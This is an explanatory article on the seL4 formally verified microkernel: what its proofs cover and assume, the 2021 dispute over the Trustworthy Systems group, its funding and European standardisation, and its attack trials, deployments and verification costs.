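# The seL4 verified kernel and the Trustworthy Systems group: what was proved, how it has held up, and what it means for provably safe AI

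## What seL4 is, and the group that built it

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that comes with a machine-checked mathematical proof: its C code does what a precise written description requires of it. Trustworthy Systems, a research group in Sydney, designed the kernel and finished the first version of the proof in 2009. Nobody had managed that for an operating-system kernel before. Gernot Heiser, a professor at UNSW Sydney (the University of New South Wales), founded the group. The kernel now runs in electric cars and defence systems, and people who want AI systems to carry mathematical guarantees of safety often cite it as a precedent.

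### Why so much depends on the kernel

An operating system sits between programs and hardware. Its kernel is the part that runs with full hardware privilege, so it can read and write any memory, drive any device, and start or stop any program. Ordinary programs run in a restricted mode (user mode) and must go through the kernel to get memory or a network connection. The kernel also keeps programs apart, for example by setting up the hardware so that a web browser cannot read a password manager's memory.

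A kernel bug can therefore do more damage than a bug in a browser. In Linux and other mainstream systems, device drivers, file systems and network code run inside the kernel with its full privileges. An attacker who finds an exploitable bug in a webcam driver may end up controlling the whole machine, including the password manager.

Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, uses a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines, so they still contain thousands of bugs even if programmers have improved a good deal since researchers worked out the rule. The public vulnerability list kept by MITRE, an American non-profit, shows about ten critical exploits a year for Linux.

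A microkernel contains only the few mechanisms that cannot run outside the kernel. Drivers, file systems and network code run as ordinary processes in user mode, so a fault in one of them no longer gives an attacker control of the whole machine. seL4 is extremely small even for a microkernel, with about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. It provides little more than threads, address spaces, a way for one process to call another, a signalling mechanism, control over processor time, and the handling of interrupts and hardware errors.

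Small size makes it feasible to prove a kernel correct, but a small kernel can still have bugs. The same rule of thumb gives between ten and thirty bugs in 10,000 lines, and Heiser notes that commercial microkernel systems, including QNX and INTEGRITY, have had critical vulnerabilities.

### Specifications, proofs and trust

Proving a program correct requires a specification, which is a mathematical description of what the program should do. For a call that sends a message, the specification would define who may send, where the message goes, and what state the kernel is in afterwards, but would leave out the pointers and loops of the C code. The program is functionally correct if the specification allows every behaviour of the code. A proof covers all of these behaviours, under assumptions that must be stated, while testing can only sample them.

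No human could reliably check a proof of this kind by eye, so the group uses a proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a formal proof. People still supply most of the argument. If they skip a case or make a false step, Isabelle/HOL rejects the proof.

The main reason seL4 has a proof and Linux does not is that verification effort grows faster than the size of the program. According to Heiser, effort rises with the square of the size of the specification, so doubling the specification roughly quadruples the work. He puts a typical monolithic kernel (one that includes drivers and other services) at about a thousand times the size of a microkernel. If the specification grew in proportion, the proof would take about a million times the effort. Splitting a system of size *n* into *k* equal modules would in theory reduce the effort from *n*² to *k*(*n*/*k*)², which is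 *n*²/*k*. With a hundred perfectly independent modules, the monolithic kernel would still take ten thousand times as much effort to verify as the microkernel. Heiser considers even that very optimistic, because the modules together would need a longer specification than the undivided system.

A trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. On a Linux machine, the claim that one program cannot read another's data depends on the entire kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. On seL4, it depends on the microkernel, the hardware, and whichever user-mode components the program relies on. Heiser excludes the seL4 kernel from the base too, because one no longer has to trust what someone has proved. This is fair only if the base includes the proof's assumptions instead.

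### Capabilities

seL4 decides who may do what by means of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token, held by a process, that names an object and the rights the process has over it. The object may be as small as one page of memory or one communication channel. The kernel keeps the tokens in its own memory, so a process can use those it has but cannot make up new ones.

Take a driver for a network card. Suppose it holds a capability for one page of memory, where it puts incoming packets, and another for one channel, which leads to the program that processes them. An attacker sends a malformed packet and takes over the driver. The attacker can now corrupt the packets in that page and send nonsense down the channel, and that is all. The driver has no token for the password manager's memory and so no way even to refer to it. (A real driver also needs access to the card, and a card that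 can write to memory by itself needs a fence of its own, which a hardware unit called an IOMMU provides.)

Most operating systems instead attach to each object a list of who may use it, and a program's authority depends on whose program it is. This allows the "confused deputy" problem, in which a service with broad rights does something harmful on behalf of a client that had no right to do it. For example, a print service that may write to any file could damage the password file if a client can name that file as the place for its output. Under a capability system, the client would have to give the service a token for the password file, which it doesn't have.

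Holders can pass capabilities on, with the same rights or fewer, and can revoke them later. The kernel manages its own memory this way too. At start-up it gives the first user process capabilities for all free memory, and it allocates nothing for itself afterwards. To create a thread, a process must supply the memory where the kernel will keep that thread's records. The kernel therefore cannot run out of memory, and no process can deprive another of memory by making the kernel use up a shared supply.

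### From NICTA to Data61

Heiser founded Trustworthy Systems at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian research centre for information technology. Gerwin Klein led the original verification. The kernel's name is short for "secure embedded L4". L4 is an older family of microkernels that the group had worked on.

The 2009 paper on the proof made the group well known. Ten years later, the paper received a Hall of Fame award from the operating-systems branch of the ACM, the main professional society in computing. The award honours the field's most influential papers that are at least ten years old. The kernel became open source in 2014, and its proofs are open too. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Older Events*, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, absorbed NICTA, including the group, into its digital arm, Data61, in mid-2015.

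The group then worked to make seL4 less dependent on any one employer. It announced plans for an seL4 Foundation in October 2019 and launched it in April 2020 under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. The seL4 Foundation was meant to coordinate development, raise money and keep claims about verification clear. CSIRO (2020) listed its founding members as Data61, UNSW and four companies: HENSOLDT Cyber, Ghost Locomotion, Cog Systems and DornerWorks. Heiser chaired the first board, which included Klein and June Andronick, who then led Trustworthy Systems at Data61. In the same announcement, Data61's acting director called cyber security "a core focus" of the organisation.

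### The 2021 dispute

Thirteen months later, in May 2021, CSIRO dropped the group. Management told staff that Trustworthy Systems no longer fitted the agency's strategy, and that staff would move to AI projects or lose their jobs. The decision was part of a restructure of Data61 that put up to 70 positions at risk. CSIRO also expected to create about 100 new positions and return to its existing headcount within two years.

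CSIRO gave two reasons for dismantling the group. A spokesperson told reporters that formal methods, the group's field, was a "mature area of technology" in which the agency had invested for years, and that it was "now well supported outside the organisation". The other reason was a shift of resources to AI. iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* noted that the government had just set aside A$50 million for a national AI centre within Data61. Larry Marshall, CSIRO's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 June that it was hard to build an Australian industry on the group's technology because it was mature and open source, so the agency had put its resources into AI, where it expected a greater national benefit.

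Heiser agreed that the group fell outside an AI strategy but disputed the word "mature". "Of course we're not AI," he told InnovationAus, and he said an agency that wanted only AI would have no use for them. His fullest replies are on his blog, microkerneldude, and they give his side of the dispute, written while he was trying to save the team. In *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done*, whose title paraphrases the CSIRO position he rejects, he compared that position to declaring combustion engines a solved problem once one had powered a car.

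The post's list of open problems is more useful. seL4 could keep programs out of each other's memory, but it could not yet fully guarantee that an urgent task, such as a control loop in a vehicle, would always meet its deadline when sharing a processor with less trusted code. Nor could it fully prevent timing channels, which leak information through how long operations take and which the Spectre attacks of 2018 had shown to be a practical danger. The group also had no proof for seL4 running on several processor cores at once. Outside the kernel, almost all drivers, file systems and applications were unverified, and verified code still cost more than ordinary code. Heiser added that CSIRO had handed back US Air Force money for the work on timing channels.

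Heiser disputed Marshall's evidence in microkerneldude's *There's more to it, Dr Marshall!* (2021), quoting from the Senate transcript. Marshall had described seL4 as a breakthrough of the early 2000s that was good for mobile phone security and that he thought was licensed to Qualcomm. Heiser answered that this was a different kernel, an earlier L4 that the group had last touched in research in 2006 and that ended up on billions of chips. He also argued that carmakers were adopting seL4 to protect self-driving software from hackers, so an agency with AI as its priority had a reason to keep the team.

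Later events support Heiser's position on the research. Proof engineers did not finish the correctness proof for the kernel's real-time configuration until June 2026, and then only for one processor architecture. The proofs for multicore systems and timing channels are still under way. CSIRO was also right that others would support the technology, but most of that support came after the decision. In the two years before July 2021, the group had shrunk from more than 50 people to fewer than 20, and Heiser said that some "really strong skills" had already gone.

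Less than two weeks after CSIRO confirmed the break-up, UNSW's School of Computer Science and Engineering promised six months' funding, to the end of 2021, to keep the rest of the team together. iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* put the team at about a dozen people by then and mentioned reports of would-be buyers, including the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. On 21 July 2021 Trustworthy Systems announced that it was back at UNSW, though the team had been working on the university's Kensington campus all along.

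### Who does what in 2026

A university team and a company now roughly divide the work that one group did at Data61. The university team builds and studies systems on top of seL4, and the company extends the kernel's proofs.

The Trustworthy Systems group at UNSW spends much of its effort on making seL4 usable. A kernel without drivers, a file system or networking is hard to build on, and Heiser concedes that most successful products so far came from teams that worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several UNSW graduates. To address this, the group is developing LionsOS, an open-source operating system for embedded devices such as payment terminals. seL4 isolates each LionsOS module in its own process, and the designer fixes in advance which modules may communicate. The modules are short. A second-year student wrote one Ethernet driver in 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same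 hardware has 4,775. The group expects to finish verifying LionsOS in 2027.

Two other UNSW projects address gaps on Heiser's 2021 list. Time protection is a set of kernel mechanisms for closing timing channels. Rob Sison, who works on its verification, reported to the seL4 Summit (2026) that rethinking the approach had removed the main reason earlier attempts kept breaking the kernel's existing correctness proofs. Pancake is a low-level programming language for writing drivers and other system components, and it is designed to make verification easier. The group is rewriting parts of LionsOS in Pancake and wants to automate more of the proving, because manual proof costs too much to apply to every driver.

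The company, Proofcraft, was founded on 14 April 2021, a few weeks before CSIRO announced the break-up. Andronick is chief executive and Klein is chief scientist. Proofcraft (2026) reports that it completed the real-time proof in June 2026 and the last of the main security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors in August. Klein is extending the proofs to a design in which each processor core runs its own copy of seL4. The seL4 Foundation looks after the kernel and its community. Its annual summit brought together the university, Proofcraft, government users and industry in Vancouver in September 2026.

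The main funders of the proofs are government agencies outside Australia. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which first looked at seL4 in 2016, paid for the security proofs on 64-bit Arm. The PROVERS programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supports LionsOS and the work of moving the real-time proof to Arm. Germany's Cyberagentur, a federal agency for cyber-security research, funds the multicore proofs and the verification of LionsOS.

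### Formal verification in a European standard

Andronick has also been trying to change what regulators count as evidence. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. European standards bodies are writing detailed standards for it. Manufacturers do not have to use them, but authorities will presume that products meeting the relevant standard comply with the law, so the wording matters.

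The standard for operating systems, EN 304 626, did not at first mention formal verification. Andronick told the seL4 Summit that the makers of a verified kernel would have got no credit for its proofs and would have had to produce weaker evidence as well, such as the results of scanning source code for memory errors. The drafters accepted all three additions that Andronick submitted, which call for formal verification of functional correctness, integrity (no process can change data without authorisation) and confidentiality (no process can learn information without authorisation).

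The first of these is in ETSI's April 2026 draft, *Cybersecurity (CYBER); Cyber Resilience Act (CRA); Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026). ETSI is the European standards body for telecommunications. A manufacturer who chooses this option must use a sound tool to prove the source code correct against a formal specification, and must list the proof's assumptions in enough detail for someone to check them on the product. This is stricter than much of what vendors publish about security.

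That draft gives seL4 a limited benefit, because a proof can replace only the source-code scan. For routers, phones, personal computers and servers, the manufacturer must also test the running software for memory errors, test its inputs at their limits, or write it in a memory-safe language. A proof does not satisfy this requirement. seL4 is written in C, so manufacturers using it would still have to run one of the two kinds of test. The proof must also cover "all security-relevant parts" of the product. The scope statement of the later August draft, which the Estonian standards catalogue lists as *Küberturvalisus (CYBER); CRA; Küberturvalisuse nõuded operatsioonisüsteemidele*, includes drivers, login services and update mechanisms among these parts. Under a literal reading, a product with a verified kernel but unverified drivers would not qualify.

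The standard is not yet final. The August draft, ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); CRA; Cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), was open for public comment until 25 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date for the final text. The first standard under the Act came out on 18 November, but it sets out general principles for all kinds of products. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the standards for particular product categories are still to come.

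## What has been proved, and under which assumptions

A manufacturer who relied on seL4 under the European standard would have to list the proof's assumptions, and that list means little without an exact statement of what was proved. There are several proofs, each connecting two descriptions of the same kernel. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes them in detail.

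### Four descriptions of one kernel

The abstract specification describes what the kernel does but not how it does it. For each system call (a program's request to the kernel), it gives the exact format of the arguments, the possible errors and the effect on the system. Its data structures are mathematical sets, lists and trees. If several results would be correct, it allows all of them.

The executable specification settles most of those choices by fixing the algorithms and data structures. The developers first wrote a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a functional programming language, and a tool translated it into Isabelle/HOL. They could connect the prototype to a hardware simulator and run real user programs on it early in the design. The proofs concern the translated version, not the Haskell program, so a mistake in the translation would not invalidate them.

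The developers then rewrote the kernel by hand in C, because Haskell programs need a runtime system that is much bigger than seL4 and relies on garbage collection, which is unsuitable for real-time work. To prove anything about C code, the group had to define mathematically what C code means. In its definition, memory is a function from addresses to bytes, and each use of a pointer requires a proof that the pointer is valid. To keep this manageable, the programmers gave up a few features of C, such as goto statements.

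Finally there is the binary, the machine code that the compiler produces and the processor runs.

### Refinement

A behaviour is a sequence of system states, as far as user programs can see them. If beh(*M*) is the set of all behaviours of a system *M*, then a concrete system *C* refines an abstract system *A* when

beh(*C*) ⊆ beh(*A*).

The concrete system can do only what the abstract one allows, and it may do less. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

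Nobody can compare all behaviours one by one, because there are infinitely many. A technique called forward simulation reduces the problem to single steps. The prover chooses a relation *R*(*a*, *c*), which holds when the abstract state *a* and the concrete state *c* describe the same situation, and shows for all states that

if *R*(*a*, *c*) and *c* → *c*′, then there is an *a*′ such that *a* → *a*′ and *R*(*a*′, *c*′).

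The abstract system can match every step of the concrete one, and the two still correspond afterwards. So if they correspond at the start, they always will. A kernel step is one complete run of the kernel, from entry to exit, such as a whole system call. Between these steps, user programs in the model can change any memory they have access to in any way, so the proof covers malicious programs too.

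### A scheduler at three levels

The scheduler decides which thread (a sequence of instructions for the processor) runs next. Suppose three threads are ready: a control loop with priority 9, a network driver with priority 5 and a logger with priority 1.

- The abstract specification allows any ready thread, or the idle thread, which does nothing. That makes four permitted outcomes.
- The executable specification has a queue for each priority. It searches from the highest priority down and takes the first thread it finds, which is the control loop.
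- The C code stores each queue as a linked list, in which every thread's record contains a pointer to the next.

In a simplified version of the proof, the abstract specification's set of ready threads contains exactly the threads in the executable specification's queues. The executable specification's search returns a thread from a queue, so that thread is in the ready set and the abstract scheduler could have picked it too. The C code stores each queue as a linked list, and following the pointers from the head of the list gives the queue's threads in the same order. The C code's search therefore finds the same thread.

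If a programmer forgot to remove a thread from its queue when the thread stopped to wait for a message, the abstract set would shrink but the queue would not. The relation between them would then not hold, and the proof would fail. If the C code searched from the lowest priority up, it would still satisfy the abstract specification, because the logger is ready. Only the comparison with the executable specification would expose the mistake. This part of the abstract specification would even allow a scheduler that always chose the idle thread.

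Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are properties that hold in every state the kernel can reach. Some of them justify a shortcut in how seL4 reuses memory. Before the kernel turns a block of free memory into a new object, it must make sure that nothing still points into the block. It checks only whether the block's capability has descendants, meaning capabilities derived from it, which avoids searching all of memory. The invariants imply that this check is enough. If an object in the block still held references, it would have a capability descended from the block's. References in seL4 also run both ways, so an object that something points to always holds a reference back. So if the block's capability has no descendants, no object in the block holds references, and nothing points into the block.

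Functional correctness rules out whole classes of bugs in the verified kernel code:

- buffer overflows, null-pointer errors and memory leaks
- arithmetic exceptions and other undefined behaviour in C
- crashes and infinite loops, since every system call finishes
- missing checks on the arguments that user programs pass in.

A driver or application running on seL4 can still have any of these bugs.

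### Taking the compiler out of the trusted base

The 2009 proof stopped at the C code, so its users still had to trust GCC, a compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Klein and colleagues first tried replacing GCC with CompCert, a compiler that has a correctness proof. The verified kernel crashed because the instructions for the linker, which joins the compiled pieces into one file, relied on GCC behavior that the C standard doesn't guarantee. This was easy to fix, but it showed that a verified compiler leaves other gaps. CompCert's proof also seems to require strict adherence to the C standard, which kernel programmers deliberately break when they turn integers into pointers.

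The group therefore used translation validation, which checks the compiler's output rather than the compiler itself. A tool loads the binary into HOL4, another proof assistant, which has a detailed model of Arm instructions tested against real processors. The tool works out what each compiled function does and converts the result into a graph. It also converts the C version into a graph. Two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, then try to prove that the binary function refines the C function. To handle loops, the tool looks for points where the two versions correspond and uses induction. If the compiler has changed what a function does, the proof should fail.

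Users must now trust the validation tool, the solvers and the model of the processor. That is a weaker guarantee than a proof entirely in Isabelle/HOL, but much better than trusting GCC. In 2014, at a moderate level of compiler optimisation, the method worked for all the originally verified functions except those that operate the hardware directly. At the higher level that seL4 normally used, it worked for 214 of 266 functions. The toolchain has since come to cover 64-bit RISC-V as well as 32-bit Arm, and Heiser reports that it now links to formal specifications of both instruction sets.

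### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

A kernel could match its specification and still be insecure if the specification let one program read another's data. The group therefore proved security theorems about the specification.

These proofs start from a policy, a graph that shows what authority each part of the system has over the others. For the network driver in the previous section, the policy would allow writing to the packet page and sending on one channel. The integrity theorem covers any kernel step from a state *s* to a state *s*′. If the authority in *s* is within the policy, the step makes only changes that the policy allows the running program to cause. A companion theorem, authority confinement, adds that the authority in *s*′ is still within the policy. Together, the theorems cover any number of steps, so a hijacked driver can't alter the password manager's memory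 or gain the right to do so, however many system calls it makes.

Availability means that one program cannot deny another the resources it is entitled to. Klein and colleagues derive this from the other two properties, because programs in full isolation cannot take each other's resources. Timing needs a separate analysis of how long the kernel can take in the worst case. The group first did this analysis for an old Arm processor, but it became outdated when Arm stopped publishing instruction timings. Heiser reports that the group has redone it for open-source RISC-V processors.

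Confidentiality is harder to state, because looking at memory afterwards does not reveal what a program has learned. The theorem therefore compares two runs. Take two states, *s* and *t*, that look the same to a group of programs P but may differ elsewhere, for example in the password manager's secrets. If the policy lets the currently running group send information to P, the two states must look the same to that group too. Then

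if *s* → *s*′ and *t* → *t*′, then *s*′ and *t*′ also look the same to P.

P therefore cannot tell which secrets the system holds. A longer argument extends this from one step to many.

Integrity carries over to the C code with almost no extra proof. It is a property of single steps, and refinement guarantees that the code takes only steps that the specification allows. If all of those steps preserve integrity, the code's steps do too.

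The same reasoning fails for confidentiality, because narrowing the permitted behaviours can create a leak. Suppose the specification is "pick any ready thread", and the code runs the logger first when a secret bit is 1 and the driver first when it is 0. The specification allows either order, so the code is a valid refinement, but the logger can work out the secret from when it runs.

To prevent this, the group wrote a second version of the abstract specification that left open no choices user programs could observe. It also changed the kernel's scheduler, which now switches between isolated groups (called domains) on a timetable that cannot depend on what any of them does. Priorities matter only within a domain. These changes are a large part of why confidentiality took about five times as much effort as integrity.

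The theorem also restricts how people can use the kernel. In the 2014 version, device interrupts had to be off, so drivers had to keep checking their devices for new data. The timetable was fixed when the kernel was compiled. In June 2026 Proofcraft finished the code and proof for a design that lets a system load new timetables while it runs, so the system can now give virtual machines long time slices while they start up and shorter ones afterwards.

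### What the proofs assume

*What the Proofs Assume*, the seL4 project's official list of assumptions, advises people to worry more about these assumptions than about errors in the proofs, because Isabelle/HOL relies on a small core of trusted code and a separate program can recheck its results.

**Hardware.** The proofs assume that the processor and memory work as the model predicts. Rowhammer attacks break this assumption by repeatedly accessing memory cells to flip bits in neighbouring ones. One flipped bit in the tables that control memory access could undo the isolation between programs, despite the proof. Klein and colleagues also had a development board that produced frequent interrupts after the kernel had switched them off. This could not happen in their model, so the code for handling such interrupts looked useless. They suggest adding known faults of this kind to the model. The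 proofs also assume that devices that write to memory by themselves are absent or well behaved, so in practice someone has to verify their drivers or use an IOMMU.

The proof assumes that about 340 lines of Arm assembly are correct. They handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct hardware access, and an error in them could let one program resume with another's data in the processor's registers. The proof also assumes that the kernel correctly clears the TLB, a small store where the processor keeps recent address lookups. If it didn't, a program could go on using a page of memory after losing its right to it. According to the thesis *Low-Level Program Verification under Cached Address Translation*, all major verified kernels make an assumption about the TLB instead of modelling it, because in such a model even a simple memory read would change the state of the program. For now, seL4's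 developers rely on testing and manual review to check the assembly code and the handling of the TLB.

The **boot code**, about 1,200 lines, sets up the kernel before the proof begins to apply. The theorems show that good states lead to good states, so they guarantee nothing if the first state is bad. The group verified the design of an earlier version of this code. The gap has clear limits because, as a developer explains in the forum thread *Which code is verified?*, the proof fails if the kernel can call any C function that has neither a proof nor an explicit assumption.

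**Configuration.** If a designer gives the network driver a capability for the password manager's memory, the kernel will let the driver access that memory. The seL4 project notes that confidentiality holds between domains, but not between arbitrary threads. To reduce mistakes, developers can use a language called capDL to specify which components should hold which capabilities, and an initialiser program sets up the system to match. Klein and colleagues report a proof that the initialiser's design either produces the right configuration or halts. They had not yet proved that its C code follows the design.

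**Timing channels.** The confidentiality theorem covers information in the kernel's memory but not information that leaks through timing. A spy program can fill the processor's cache with its own data, let another program run, and then time its own reads. A slow read means the other program pushed that data out, which reveals part of what it was doing. Time protection gives each domain its own section of the large shared cache. On each switch between domains, the kernel also wipes the smaller caches inside the processor core. Wiping can take longer when there is more to wipe, so the kernel always waits until a fixed time has passed.

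Researchers have tested these mechanisms on Arm and Intel processors and ported them to RISC-V, but the proof is unfinished. In July, Sison (2026) reported in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that work on the abstract specification was still in progress and that work on the C code would follow. The proof will depend entirely on what Sison calls a new hardware–software contract, so it will apply only to processors that satisfy that contract.

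Shared memory makes this harder. Suppose a sender may pass data to a receiver but should get no information back. The receiver changes what is in the cache when it reads the shared page, and the sender can detect the change. Copying the data to separate memory avoids the leak but is slow. The group is now using RISC-V hardware that can wipe one section of the shared cache at a time.

The proofs cover seL4 running on one processor core. They assume that each entry into the kernel runs as a single uninterrupted step, but a second core could change a queue while the first was reading it. Klein is working on a design called a static multikernel, which avoids most of this problem by giving each core its own copy of the kernel.

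A proof cannot show that the specification describes what people want. Heiser and his co-authors conceded in 2009 that the kernel has exactly the bugs its specification has, but argued that the abstract specification is a third the length of the C code and much easier to reason about. The security theorems also help, because they test the specification against things users care about.

But Sison makes the more specific criticism that seL4 "has not been proved functionally correct enough to verify its users". Suppose a program asks to receive a message and none has arrived. The kernel pauses the program and runs others. Many system calls later, another program sends a signal and the first one resumes. The first program's developer wants a guarantee about the whole wait, from request to reply. The existing specification describes each entry into the kernel separately, and Sison knows of no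 one who has verified calls that wait for other programs in this way. The team has proved parts of this guarantee, such as that a receive request leaves most of the program's kernel state unchanged. The gap matters for anyone who wants to prove a complete system correct, including the LionsOS team, but it doesn't weaken the isolation theorems.

### Status in late 2026

Each proof applies to particular configurations of the kernel, and coverage differs between processors. In the table, "binary" means that translation validation is available.

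| Processor | Functional correctness | Binary | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes (2024) | No | Yes (2025) | Yes (August 2026) |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Intel | Yes | No | No | No |

On 64-bit Arm, users therefore still have to trust the compiler. Proofcraft has started on the proof of system initialisation there.

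The table covers the standard kernel. The real-time version, called MCS (for "mixed-criticality systems"), limits how much processor time each task can use. In Heiser's example, an Ethernet driver can interrupt a vehicle's control loop to collect incoming packets, but it may run for only 2 microseconds in every 10, so it can never take more than 20% of the processor. Proofcraft's June 2026 proof establishes functional correctness for MCS on RISC-V. When Heiser's article appeared in March, both this proof and the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm were still pending, and he expected the MCS verification to finish in 2027. Proofcraft has not announced integrity or confidentiality proofs for MCS, so a carmaker that needs guaranteed deadlines cannot yet have the full set of security theorems as well.

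## Attack trials, deployments and the cost of proof

The theorems cover one small program, the kernel, but a carmaker or an air force has to protect a whole vehicle, and most of its software is unverified. The best public test of whether a verified kernel helps protect such a vehicle was done on a helicopter.

### A helicopter and a drone

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) aimed to keep real vehicles safe under cyber attack. One of them was the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the seL4 team, reports that in 2013 a "red team" of professional penetration testers attacked the original aircraft, which Boeing had designed for safety rather than security. They gained enough access that they could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

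Boeing's engineers then refitted the mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. (A separate flight computer controls the motors.) They worked in four steps:

1. They put the existing Linux software, unchanged, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself.
2. They split the software across several virtual machines, with only narrow channels between them.
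3. They rewrote the communication, cryptography and mission-management parts as small programs without Linux, in a language that prevents many memory errors. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine, and they treated it as untrusted.
4. They worked out what the whole arrangement guaranteed.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew a routine mission in Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while software planted by the red team attacked it from inside. The red team had all the code and documentation, and the organisers had given them full administrator rights in the camera's virtual machine, as if they had already broken into it. A second attack came from a virus on a USB stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls.

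Linux probably has exploitable bugs, so the administrator rights made this a better test by showing whether an attacker who controlled Linux could break out of it. The worst this attacker could do was send false data to the mission manager, which checks what it receives.

The comparison with 2013 doesn't isolate the kernel's effect, because the engineers had also changed the architecture and the programming language. An unverified microkernel with the same partitions might also have survived that flight. The team's argument that the partitions made the whole system secure was partly informal, because they had theorems about the kernel and some of the code connecting the components, but none about the complete mission computer.

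DARPA let a less select group of attackers try to hack an seL4-based drone at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021, under the title "Steal This Drone". Heiser reports that nobody compromised the seL4-based system, but not how many people tried or for how long. A failed attack shows only what those attackers could not do in the time they had. If nobody at DEF CON tried to flip bits in memory or exploit a timing channel, the result is no evidence about either. Trials have an advantage over proofs because they use real hardware and can expose a false assumption.

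### Products, and why there are not more of them

The most visible commercial user is the Chinese carmaker NIO, which first shipped seL4 in its ONVO L60 in 2024 and has since added it to updated versions of other models. Another company, MEP, uses it in a system for communication between aircraft and the ground. Heiser also mentions national security systems but gives no details. Britain's NCSC told the seL4 Summit that it had spent the last few years building products and systems on the kernel.

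This shows that seL4 is fast and flexible enough for real products. It is weaker evidence of security, since a car that nobody is known to have hacked may not have attracted a capable attacker. seL4's market share is also still small. A speaker from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, said that more than 275 million cars use QNX, an unverified commercial rival.

Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" and blames its slow uptake on missing drivers and services and a shortage of experts. Several adopters therefore had to build an operating system first. NIO wrote SkyOS for its cars, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory wrote Magnetite for satellites.

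LionsOS, the UNSW group's system, is meant to spare others that work. Its own drivers are short, but no one will rewrite every existing driver, so it can also run an unmodified Linux driver in a virtual machine. This is slower, and the driver then depends on all of Linux, so Heiser advises against using one for a safety-critical device. A fault in the driver still cannot spread to the rest of the system.

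Kry10 OS, a commercial alternative, supervises processes and can restart them. The company has written a manual on building systems with it that could pass safety certification. Martin Dehnel-Wild, Kry10's chief scientist, told the summit that the remaining obstacles to formal methods were "largely self-inflicted". He blamed over-promising, tools that are painful to use, and researchers who stay in the lab rather than support customers. He wants attacks to cost so much that adversaries go elsewhere, a more modest aim than perfect security.

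Companies with old software can copy Boeing's approach. DornerWorks is building tools that let satellite makers run their existing flight software in a virtual machine on Magnetite and move programs out one at a time, while keeping the system working at every stage. Certification is a harder problem. The organisers of a summit panel described a deadlock in which regulators will not require formal verification until the tools and suppliers mature, while nobody invests in maturing them without a market.

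### What the first proof cost

Accounts of the original proof put the effort at either 20 or 11 person-years and the length at either 200,000 or 165,000 lines. All four figures come from the 2009 paper by Heiser and his co-authors, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 20 person-years | All work on the proof, including about 9 person-years on research, tools and reusable libraries |
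| 11 person-years | The proof about seL4 itself |
| 200,000 lines | All the Isabelle text, including libraries and automatically generated proofs |
| 165,000 lines | The proofs about seL4 that people wrote by hand |

So the 20 person-years figure belongs with 200,000 lines, and the 11 person-years figure with 165,000. Heiser complained about other people's mistakes with these numbers in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, a post on his blog microkerneldude. But his own 2026 article paired 11 person-years with 200,000 lines, which makes the team look about a fifth more productive than it was.

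Designing and programming the kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C, took another 2.2 person-years not included in any of these figures. The team estimated that building and verifying a second, similar kernel would take about 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof. Writing a kernel like seL4 with no special assurance would take 4 person-years, according to a standard cost model. A high-level security certificate for seL4 would cost $87 million under an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code.

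Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, the team had counted 16 defects in it, found through student projects and a port to Intel processors. The proof exposed another 144. Most were simple mistakes: typos, misreadings of the specification, or changes made in one place but not another. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to mean "no interrupt", but one piece of code checked for zero. Many of these mistakes could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

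The figures show that ordinary use had missed a lot of obvious mistakes, but not that proof finds nine times as many bugs as testing. The students were using the kernel for their projects and were not a test team. They also came first, so the proof could find only the bugs they had left. The figures leave out the design flaws that an earlier stage of the proof had exposed. That stage led to about 500 changes to the two specifications, about half of which dealt with bugs.

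Changing a verified kernel takes extra work, and how much depends on what the change touches. The team needed a day to design and write a new system call that combined several existing ones, and less than a week to adjust the proof. Adding reply capabilities, which are single-use tokens that let a program answer its caller, changed less than 5% of the code, but re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under tightly controlled conditions. Now it did so in the middle of sending a message, and some of the statements the proof needed turned out to be false.

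### Why the cost grows with the square

Reply capabilities took so much work to verify because proof engineers have to show that every kernel operation preserves every invariant. A kernel with 10 operations and 10 invariants would need 100 small proofs, and one twice as large, with 20 of each, would need 400.

Matichuk and colleagues found empirically in 2015 that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the length of the formal statement it proved. Heiser applies this result to whole systems, and his blog post includes figures for checking it. SeKVM, a verified core for running virtual machines, has a specification of 1,700 lines and a proof of 24,000. seL4's specification, at 4,900 lines, is 2.9 times as long. If proof length grew in proportion to specification length, seL4's proof would have about 69,000 lines. The square rule gives about 200,000, which is much closer to the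 actual 165,000.

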